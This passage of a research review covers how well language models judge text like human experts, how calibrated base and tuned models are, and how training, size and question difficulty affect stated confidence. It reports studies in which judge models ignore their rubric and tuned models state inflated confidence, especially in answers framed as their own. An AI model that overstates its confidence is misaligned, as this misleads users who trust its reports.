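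Model size alone did not predict agreement with human experts. With the short rubric, agreement on personalisation was 0.22 for the Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters and −0.13 for the one with 9 billion. With the guidelines, the larger model did better. On toxicity, the guidelines raised agreement from −0.40 to 0.76 for the larger Qwen and from −0.54 to 0.64 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, bigger changes than any that came from size. Without the guidelines, the Llama had partly reversed the toxicity scale, on which 5 means "not toxic", and flipping its scores would have raised its agreement to 0.39. On bias and personalisation, the guidelines raised agreement for some models and lowered it for others.

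Janusko and colleagues also trained a soft prompt for each model and each quality. This is a set of 32 vectors placed before the text, which the model processes like words although they don't correspond to real ones. Training adjusts the vectors to make the model predict the human scores, and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The researchers used about 9,600 rated replies.

Agreement rose in all 12 combinations of model and quality. The smallest Qwen's agreement on bias rose from −0.76 to 0.75. The larger Qwen beat GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three qualities, but those two were given only the short rubric and weren't trained on the ratings. The researchers tried two ways of starting the training and reported whichever did better on the test data, which slightly inflates the results. But most of the gains also appeared in repeated runs, and the toxicity prompts improved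 agreement on a different dataset, so the models had learned more than how often the raters gave each score.

### Poor judgement or an unstated standard?

The chatbot results show that a judge can score badly because it has not been given the raters' criteria. One model's score rose from −0.40 to 0.76 once it was given the guidelines, so it could evidently already recognise toxic replies well enough, and its low score came largely from how it used the scale. The soft-prompt results suggest the same, because it would be surprising if 32 vectors taught a small model what bias is.

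Instructions also mattered in TASTE, though less. Showing models the researchers' rubric raised Fable 5 from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 40% to 55%, but Kimi K3 only from 58% to 59%. Adding examples of researchers' past judgements raised Kimi K3 to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' written explanations suggest that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a certain researcher liked.

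Some of the models' mistakes went against their instructions. The rubric asks judges to set aside how well a proposal answers its question, because all the proposals answer it well enough. Yet the models appeared to base their choice on this in 42% of their explanations for pairs written for the same question, compared with 5% for other pairs. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, but on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals, which should make no difference, also moved a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points.

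A better rubric could not remove the whole gap, because the researchers do not fully share a standard. About 21% of their disagreements came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and 23% from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. A rubric could fix the weights, but only carrying out the research could settle whether a technique works. TASTE compares models with researchers' preferences, not with how the projects turned out, so when Fable 5 and a researcher prefer different proposals, it counts the model as wrong even if the model's choice would have taught us more. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and three supplied 79, so a model with excellent judgement could lose points by disagreeing with a few people.

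## Are larger base models better calibrated?

Base models of every size are close to calibrated when they predict the next token or give a short factual answer, so larger models have little room to improve. The main evidence that size helps comes from multiple-choice questions. In long passages, base models write text that is more random than human writing, and for prose this improves very slowly with size.

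### Multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. Each question labelled its answer options with letters, such as "(B) George Washington", and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter. Many of the questions came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models.

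Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and the largest model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt also helped. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation across the BIG-Bench tasks, and a model could be well calibrated on a task it was bad at, so the improvement with size wasn't simply a result of larger models answering more questions correctly.

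The format of the question mattered a great deal. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples did not fix this. A model can choose between George Washington and Barack Obama by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge that every other option is wrong.

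Kadavath and colleagues did not expect good calibration when a model writes its own answer without seeing any options. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model splits its probability between them, so the probability of either wording understates the model's confidence in that answer. To avoid this problem, they showed the model an answer it had written and asked whether it was true. The probability of "true" was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated without examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated when examples were added, and larger models usually did better.

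They also trained each model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model was well calibrated on new trivia questions. On a story-completion test, its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. Training it on stories and other tasks as well lowered the score to 0.11. So even a large model that is well calibrated on one kind of question may be poorly calibrated on another.

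### Next-token probabilities

A more direct test is whether the probabilities of individual tokens are right. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tested this on recent web text with 45 public base models of 7 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fitted a simple correction to the probability each model gave its most likely token. If a model's 70% predictions came true only 60% of the time, the correction would lower them to about 60%, and the model's loss would fall. The researchers fitted the correction on half of the texts, measured its effect on the other half, then swapped the halves.

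The correction never reduced a model's loss by more than 0.044%. If there were only two possible tokens, and a model gave a 70% probability to one that occurred 60% of the time, correcting that would reduce its loss by 3.2%, so the errors in these models are tiny. The errors also don't consistently grow or shrink with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the reduction in loss fell from 0.022% for the smallest model to 0.001% for the largest, but in the Pythia family it rose from 0.0004% at 160 million parameters to 0.044% at 12 billion.

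The test could miss some errors because it leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. More flexible corrections gained more, but still less than 0.34%.

A model can be well calibrated and still predict text poorly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it ignored the context and always assigned each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. A larger model can therefore use the context to predict text better without any change in calibration.

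### Answers grouped by meaning

Users care whether an answer is right, however the model words it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore ask a model the same question 50 times and group the answers by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers to "What is the capital of France?" mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. If the model is semantically calibrated, its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

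Next-token training does not aim at this, since it scores the model one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it should happen anyway. Suppose that on questions with 70% confidence, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on whether the model picks this answer is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, this would fall to

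−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

The model could reduce its loss this way without learning any new facts. It would only have to make every wording of its top answer less likely by the same factor and everything else more likely. Training is meant to lower the loss, so it should already have made such a simple change. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They do not prove that training finds every easy improvement, but they consider this a fairly mild assumption.

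The improvement is easy only if the model can predict its own answer. An answer about the capital of France might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The capital". To make "Paris" less likely overall, the model has to adjust the probabilities of these first words, so before writing anything it needs to estimate how likely it is to end up saying "Paris". It doesn't need to know whether "Paris" is correct. The researchers show that, given such estimates at each point in the answer, the adjustment takes only a little extra computation.

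They tested the theory on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Each prompt included five solved examples. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or, for mathematics, after reasoning step by step. In all, the researchers ran more than 650 evaluations.

Nearly all the base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Companies rarely publish how much data and computation they train with, so Nakkiran and colleagues also used accuracy as a rough measure of scale. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error.

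This does not contradict Kadavath and colleagues, because the two studies measure confidence differently. A small model may favour the right answer but be bad at matching it to a letter. Greater size and solved examples could both help with the matching, although neither study tests this explanation. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examined the confidence that models state in words. The median was between 80% and 100% at every size, so calibration improved only because larger models were right more often.

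The argument about the loss implies only that a model will match the answers in its training text, and most of those answers may repeat a misconception. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect that models could be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found that their large models were well calibrated on that test, but those models could see the correct answer among the options.

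### DPO and step-by-step reasoning

The theory covers only models trained with the next-token loss, including instruction-tuned models but not those trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the Mistral 7B base model with two Zephyr models built on it, one with instruction tuning only and one with DPO as well. The base and instruction-tuned models were much better calibrated than the DPO model.

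Loss of variety does not explain this by itself, since Liu found that the two stages narrowed the Zephyr models' answers about equally. But the stages differ in how they treat overconfidence, which next-token loss penalises steeply and DPO with a small β can favour.

Step-by-step reasoning breaks the theory's other condition, because a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard mathematics problem before it has done the working. Base models that reasoned step by step were indeed poorly calibrated on mathematics, but underconfident rather than overconfident. For example, suppose that on each of many problems, 30 of a model's 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 are spread over many wrong ones. The model's confidence in its most common answer is 60%, but that answer is right every time.

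Whether this is a fault depends on how people use the model. Someone who reads a single solution will get a wrong one 40% of the time, so 60% is the right level of confidence, but someone who takes the most common answer from 50 solutions should be far more than 60% confident in it.

The researchers also tested the condition directly by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's final answers would be distributed. The models were well calibrated where the add-ons could learn this easily. The add-ons struggled, and calibration was worse, when the models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered in full sentences. Size may therefore matter at the very bottom of the range, where a model has trouble predicting even its own short answers.

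### Long passages

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measures calibration over whole passages. A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its loss on text that people wrote. Roughly, this means it is as uncertain when generating its own text as when predicting people's.

The 60/40 example shows how this works for a single choice. With natural logarithms, so that entropy and loss are in the same units:

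| Probability the model gives A | Entropy of its answers | Loss on people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 55% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The model that gives A a 90% probability has too little entropy, and the one that gives it 55% has slightly too much. The model that tosses a coin is calibrated even though its split is wrong.

Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models from four families, ranging from 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories from Reddit and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over a passage, so people's writing does not become harder to predict as it goes on. But the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. In one model's samples, very low-entropy passages were repetitive or copied from existing text, and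 very high-entropy passages were gibberish.

The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. During training, a model always continues text that a person wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. An odd word makes the context less like the training data, so the next word is more likely to be odd too.

### Why more data helps so slowly

Cao and colleagues use a simple model of this process to predict how much scale should help. They assume that a language model goes off course as soon as it produces an item it saw only once in training, and stays off course for the rest of the passage. If the chance of this at each step is a small number q, the chance that it has happened by step t is about qt. The average entropy therefore rises linearly, at a rate proportional to q. How fast calibration improves with more data depends on how fast q falls.

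In human language, a few items are very common and many are rare. Suppose the probability of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^α. The tenth most common item is then a tenth as common as the first if α = 1, and about a thirtieth as common if α = 1.5. Rare items therefore make up less of the text when α is larger.

Now suppose the training data contains m items in total, counting repeats:

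1. An item with probability p appears about mp times, so the items that appear exactly once mostly have probabilities of around 1/m or less.
2. The probability 1/i^α falls to about 1/m at rank i = m^(1/α). The number of items that appear exactly once therefore grows in proportion to m^(1/α).
3. Each of these items makes up 1/m of the training data. Their combined share is m^(1/α) / m, or m^(1/α − 1).

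This share is q, so q is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). If α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and ten times as much data reduces q by 54%. If α is 1.1, the exponent is −0.09, and the same increase reduces q by only 19%. A larger dataset contains more examples of many rare items, but it also introduces new ones that appear only once.

Cao and colleagues estimated α from how often words appear in each kind of text, then compared the predicted exponents with those they measured:

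| | Wikipedia | Stories | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.92 | 1.11 | 1.5 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.09 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| Measured, Pythia and Llama 2 | about 0 | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.10, a model would need 10^10, or ten billion, times as much data to reduce its calibration error tenfold. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and ten billion times that is far more than people have ever written. The newer models' exponent of −0.13 would still require about 50 million times as much data. For code, an exponent of −0.35 would require about 700 times as much, a large but conceivable increase.

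The exact factors are uncertain, partly because the analysis measures how the error changes with the number of parameters and assumes that developers increase the amount of data in proportion. Some exponents are also based on very few models, only three for Llama 2. The prediction for Wikipedia is also uncertain, because the derivation allows for an unlimited number of items, whose probabilities can only add up to 1 if α is greater than 1. The link between rare items and slow improvement is plausible but not well established, because the evidence covers only three kinds of text.

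The difference between older and newer model families may be more informative than the exponents. Cao and colleagues suspect that newer models do better because developers now add a late stage of training on higher-quality, less varied text. If so, the choice of data matters as well as the amount. They can't confirm this because the developers of three of the four families have not published full training details.

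### Reducing entropy without losing variety

Developers and users reduce the excess entropy by making unlikely tokens even less likely, for example by lowering the temperature. Cao and colleagues found that the temperature that removed the calibration error was similar for models of different sizes, as we would expect if errors build up about as fast in larger models as in smaller ones. But lowering the temperature raised the loss on human text, because the models then gave too little probability to unusual things that people do write. Instruction tuning also generally lowered entropy and raised this loss, and it left the largest models with too little entropy.

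Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is not inevitable. Their method adjusts the probability of each possible next token according to how uncertain the rest of the passage would be if the model chose it. The new probability is proportional to

p^(1 + λ) × e^(−λ × expected entropy of the rest)

where p is the original probability and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, but the expected entropy of the rest is 100 after one and 110 after the other. With λ = 0.02, the first becomes e^0.2, or 1.22, times as likely as the second, a split of about 55 to 45. Lowering the temperature would leave them equal, because it takes no account of what comes next.

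The proof assumes that someone can train networks to predict the expected entropy accurately on new text. Under that assumption, the method brings a model's entropy close to its loss, within a margin that depends on the networks' errors, and never raises the loss. Nobody could run it as it stands, because it needs a separate network for every possible token at every step, or 100 million networks for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a passage of 1,000 steps.

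### How short answers can be calibrated when long passages are not

Length is the most obvious reason a model can be well calibrated on short answers but not over long passages. If the chance of going off course is 0.1% at each token, it is 0.5% over a five-token answer but 63% over 1,000 tokens. Semantic calibration also hides much of the excess randomness because it groups answers by meaning. A strangely worded answer still counts as "Paris", but the strange wording adds to the entropy.

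The argument about easy reductions in loss helps explain why training fixes one problem and not the other. Excess entropy also raises the loss, and a model could lower its loss by making likely passages, taken as a whole, slightly more likely and unlikely ones less so. But to do this one token at a time, it would have to predict how uncertain the rest of the passage would be after each possible token. That is much harder than predicting whether it is about to output "Paris", so training could easily fail to make this improvement.

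Step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems fit this account. They are longer than direct answers, and a base model's final answers vary so much between solutions that its confidence in the most common one is too low. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting the final answer in advance. Accumulated errors could also contribute, but neither they nor Cao and colleagues measured how much.

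## Does further training damage calibration, and have newer models recovered it?

Further training usually makes models overconfident, but how much depends on the training method. Some 2026 models state confidence that matches their accuracy fairly well, while others are still far too confident.

### Which stage does the damage

GPT-4 is the best-known case. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the final one on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI looked at the probabilities each version assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and checked how often options with a given probability were correct. The base model was highly calibrated, but the final model was significantly less so after further training that included RLHF.

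GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the further training, and it did much better afterward on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. So the training made the model's confidence less accurate without making its answers worse. OpenAI did not describe the training in enough detail for outsiders to tell which stage was responsible.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested small open models on predicting ordinary text, recalling names in sentences from Wikipedia, and answering MMLU questions. Among eight base models from the Pythia family, the larger ones were better calibrated, mainly on the names and MMLU. None of the eight scored much above chance on MMLU, but the larger ones were less confident in their answers, which better matched their low accuracy.

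The researchers then tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Instruction tuning generally made its calibration worse, and more passes over the same examples usually did more harm. Examples written by a GPT model did more damage than an equal number written by volunteers. After one pass over the volunteers' examples, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than before tuning, and its calibration worsened only with later passes. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' examples did less harm because they were more varied. Repetition probably matters too, since seeing the same few answers repeatedly can make a model overconfident in its answers to new questions.

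RLHF did no significant further harm, but this is weak evidence that RLHF doesn't damage calibration. GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the responses, and the model had already lost much of its calibration in instruction tuning. The researchers also used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. LoRA had greatly reduced the damage from instruction tuning, so it may have protected the model during RLHF too. In Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of Mistral and Zephyr models, by contrast, DPO did much more harm than instruction tuning, so the more harmful stage seems to vary with how a model is trained.

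### Why rewards encourage certainty

Suppose a model cannot tell ten problems apart, and the correct answer is A for seven of them and B for three. If the model answers A 70% of the time and B the rest, it will be right on average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always answers A, it will be right 70% of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore favours giving A a probability of 100%, while next-token training on the correct answers would favour 70%.

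If training exaggerates confidence in the same way everywhere, developers can easily undo the damage. Kadavath and colleagues tried this on an RLHF-trained model that looked very badly calibrated. They set its temperature to 2.5, which means raising each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With two options, a confidence of 89% becomes 70%, while 50% stays at 50%. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The same temperature largely fixed the model's calibration on three tests.

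Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature cannot repair. A temperature would fail, for example, if a model had 99% confidence in all its history and chemistry answers but got 95% of the history answers and only 70% of the chemistry answers right. Any temperature would give both subjects the same new confidence, which can't match both accuracy rates.

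### Six models before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the GPT-4 comparison with six newer open models. When they gave the tuned models plain text, as one would a base model, tuning raised average MMLU accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8% but also raised average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. With the chat format, in which markers separate the user's text from the assistant's, accuracy rose slightly more, to 72.9%, and ECE rose to 0.22.

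The paper gives the total increase in ECE as 15.8%, meaning 15.8 percentage points (0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1), so ECE more than tripled.

| | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, chat format | Share of wrong answers, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
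| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

In each family, the larger tuned model is better calibrated, but mostly because it makes fewer mistakes. A model with complete confidence in every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate, and both Gemma models come very close to that. The larger Gemma model seems to be as confident as the smaller one but right more often. ECE is between 80% and 90% of the error rate for the Qwen models, and just over half of it for the Llama models at both sizes. Six models is a small sample, but confidence appears to depend far more on a model's family than on its size.

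Tuned models were also worse calibrated than base models when the researchers asked them directly how likely an answer was to be right. When the researchers put the same answer in the assistant's part of the conversation instead of the user's, so that it appeared to be the model's own, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a difference of 8 to 22 points.

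This is surprising, because a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model assumes it would not have given an answer without good reason. In the MMLU test, however, they put all four options in the assistant's part of the conversation, one at a time, including options the model would never have chosen. Only one option could be right, so its confidence in the four should have added up to 100%, but the total was between about 200% and 315%. When the options appeared to come from the user, the total was 135% to 243%. Attributing an answer to the user therefore improves calibration without retraining, but the model is still overconfident.

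### Reasoning training in mathematics

Reasoning training rewards correct answers and usually gives no credit for justified doubt. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this makes models overconfident. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of competition-style problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 88% to over 98% during training.

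| Average over five tests | Token probabilities, before | After | Stated confidence, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on positive calibration error (PCE), which is like ECE but counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. PCE rose when they measured confidence by token probabilities, but fell when they used the model's stated confidence. ECE fell with both measures of confidence, because accuracy improved by about 11 points.

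The rise in PCE is also hard to interpret. Under the paper's formula, PCE can't be higher than ECE, because it adds up only some of the same gaps. Yet several of the reported values are higher. The calculation may have used the number of answers in the overconfident groups as the denominator instead of the total. In that case, PCE could rise because fewer answers were overconfident but those few were more overconfident.

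AUROC gives better evidence of harm. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. After training, AUROC fell for both kinds of confidence, to 0.532 for stated confidence. The model solved more problems, but its stated confidence was almost no help in deciding which solutions to trust.

Ma and colleagues also argue that a model trained only to be correct will put all its probability on a single response. They prove that such a model gets the maximum reward, but a model that divides its probability among several correct responses gets the maximum too. In any case, certainty is harmless on a problem that the model always solves, but harmful when the model is just as certain about new problems that it gets wrong.

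### How well current models state their confidence

Outsiders can rarely repeat the original GPT-4 test on today's leading models, because companies seldom give access to token probabilities or base models. Most recent tests instead ask a model to state its confidence and check how well that matches its accuracy. These tests can't show whether the calibration of its internal probabilities has recovered.

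ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some questions required mental images of moving objects, some required exact calculation, and some asked for a particular word in a well-known book. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A human volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and one minute for each.

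Two models had slightly better Brier scores than the volunteer, but they also answered more questions correctly, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. To separate accuracy from calibration, we can calculate the score each model would have got by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. A model that is right 76% of the time would score 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
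|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Varying confidence from question to question cut this score by half for the volunteer, by 43% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The volunteer judged their own answers better than either model did, and also had the lowest ECE. With only one volunteer, this is weak evidence about people in general. The models' lead of 0.002 is also smaller than the variation between their own runs. Still, the best models are close to a careful person on this test.

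Other models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done equally well by stating 69% every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done far better by stating 55%. Flash-Lite was one of the newest Google models in the test, so calibration does not always improve with each generation. The Claude models did improve steadily, with the Brier score falling from 0.191 for Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6.

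In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked 19 language models, including more recent ones, to label texts for qualities such as emotion, politeness and political ideology, and to state their confidence in each label. A label counted as right if it matched the one in the original dataset. The ECE therefore measures how well a model predicts when it will agree with human labellers, so this test is closer to human judgement than most tests of calibration.

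Three Anthropic models were much better calibrated than the other 16 models. Over 15 tasks, the median ECE was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5, while the other models' medians ranged from 0.167 to 0.333. Greater accuracy does not explain the difference, since Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best median macro-F1 (an accuracy score that gives each label equal weight) but an ECE of 0.189.

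The main difference is how often the models claim to be nearly certain:

| Median task | Share of labels with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 74% |

Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful for ranking labels. Ibrahim and Zaki kept only a model's most confident labels, measured their accuracy, and averaged the result over every possible cut-off. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.80, with Fable 5.1 just behind and Opus 5 at 0.78. The measure also rewards overall accuracy, but the scores suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro could work about as well as Opus 5 for choosing which labels a person should check, even though its figure of 90% shouldn't be taken literally.

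Conversely, a model can have a low ECE without being useful. An untuned base model with 0.6 billion parameters produced labels about as poor as random guesses, yet its median ECE was 0.144, lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers read the base model's confidence from its probabilities instead of asking for it.

The Anthropic models' lead may be smaller than it looks. Ibrahim and Zaki ran the OpenAI and Google models at low reasoning effort, and in tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort. Each task also had at most 500 texts, so the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval for Opus 5 of 0.046 to 0.137. When the confidence groups held equal numbers of labels instead of covering equal ranges of the scale, Sonnet 5 lost much of its advantage, but Opus 5 kept its lead.

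### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model that doubts its answer can also decline to give one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

The hallucination rate does not measure calibration. Suppose two models with the same knowledge each have a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 easier questions and a 20% chance on each of 50 harder ones. The first model answers everything and states these chances correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated. It gets 45 questions wrong and never abstains, so its hallucination rate is 100%. The second model answers the 50 easier questions, claims complete certainty each time, and abstains on the rest. It is overconfident, because five of its answers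 are wrong, but its hallucination rate is 5/55, or 9%.

The rate depends on how sure a model must be before it answers, and the right threshold depends on how bad a mistake is. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses three, answering raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. If wrong answers lose nothing, the model should always guess. A company can lower its model's rate by training it to abstain more often, even if the model gets no better at judging which of its answers are right.

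A model may also decline for reasons other than doubt. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, most refusals came when models had to give a particular word from a book. These refusals came mainly from OpenAI's models and Gemini 2.5, and most were about copyright. The Claude and Gemini 3.1 models almost never refused, so they could show doubt only through the confidence they stated.

### Size, training or difficulty?

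How overconfident a model looks depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A model that always states 80% confidence is overconfident on a test where it gets 60% right and underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. Before its reasoning training, Ma and colleagues' Qwen model had an expected calibration error of 0.075 on a set of problems where it was right 85% of the time, and 0.486 on a set where it was right 20% of the time.

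*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from law school admissions, and most of them were underconfident on easier science questions. Psychologists have long known that people show the same "hard–easy effect".

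The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual chance. The models' stated confidence rose as the range widened, but much too little. It averaged 34% for guesses within one year, when the actual chance was 10%, and 81% for guesses within 20 years, when the actual chance was 92%.

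LifeEval also shows that training affects calibration when difficulty is the same for every model. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 share a base model, and their guesses about age had almost the same average chance of being right (53.3% and 54.4%). But V3 had an ECE of 0.124, compared with 0.031 for R1. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models, though their guesses were again about equally good. Michael and colleagues asked the chat models to think step by step too, so written reasoning alone does not explain the gap.

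This seems to conflict with the result that reasoning training made Qwen's confidence less informative. The difference in tasks may explain it. A model that knows roughly how long people live can work out the chance that a guess will be close. But a wrong solution to a hard mathematics problem may look just as convincing as a right one, so more reasoning won't necessarily reveal the mistake. The commercial reasoning models also went through other training that could have improved their stated confidence.

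A model can be well calibrated on one task and poorly calibrated on another. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses between given labels and returns a probability for each. Its developer says it trained Jev specifically to give calibrated answers. On a task about features of Indian English, Jev had an ECE of 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models in the main comparison. On a task about empathy, it gave its chosen label a probability of at least 90% for 78% of the texts, but only 38% of those labels were correct.

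The evidence that size improves calibration is weaker. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the larger model of each generation had the better Brier score, and conclude that scale improves calibration. But larger models are usually more accurate, and higher accuracy alone improves the Brier score. On ECE, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the larger Opus 4.5 (0.110 against 0.141), and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.188 against 0.198). Difficulty best explains why the same model is overconfident on one test and not on another, and training best explains why models differ on the same test. Larger models help mainly because they are right more often, so they have fewer mistakes to be overconfident about.

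## Where does scale make models less like people?

Larger models come closer to people on many moral and opinion questions, but they get worse at predicting how long people take to read a word. They also easily answer many exam questions that students find hard. In these cases the models have mostly become better than people at the underlying task, which is a different problem from making mistakes that people would not make. A model that solves every exam question is a poor stand-in for a student, but it works very well for a user who just wants the answer. Mistakes on easy tasks can mislead users, because they have no reason to check the model's answers.

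### Reading times

People generally spend longer on words they do not expect. Researchers measure reading time by tracking readers' eyes or by having readers press a button to reveal each word (self-paced reading). They can use a language model to calculate how unexpected each word is, as its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the word. In base 2, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits.

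To test a model, researchers first fit a regression that predicts reading times from simple features, such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. They then add the model's surprisal at each word and measure how much the fit improves. The regression estimates how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, so a model whose surprisals are lower overall can still predict reading times well if they are higher for the words on which readers slow down.

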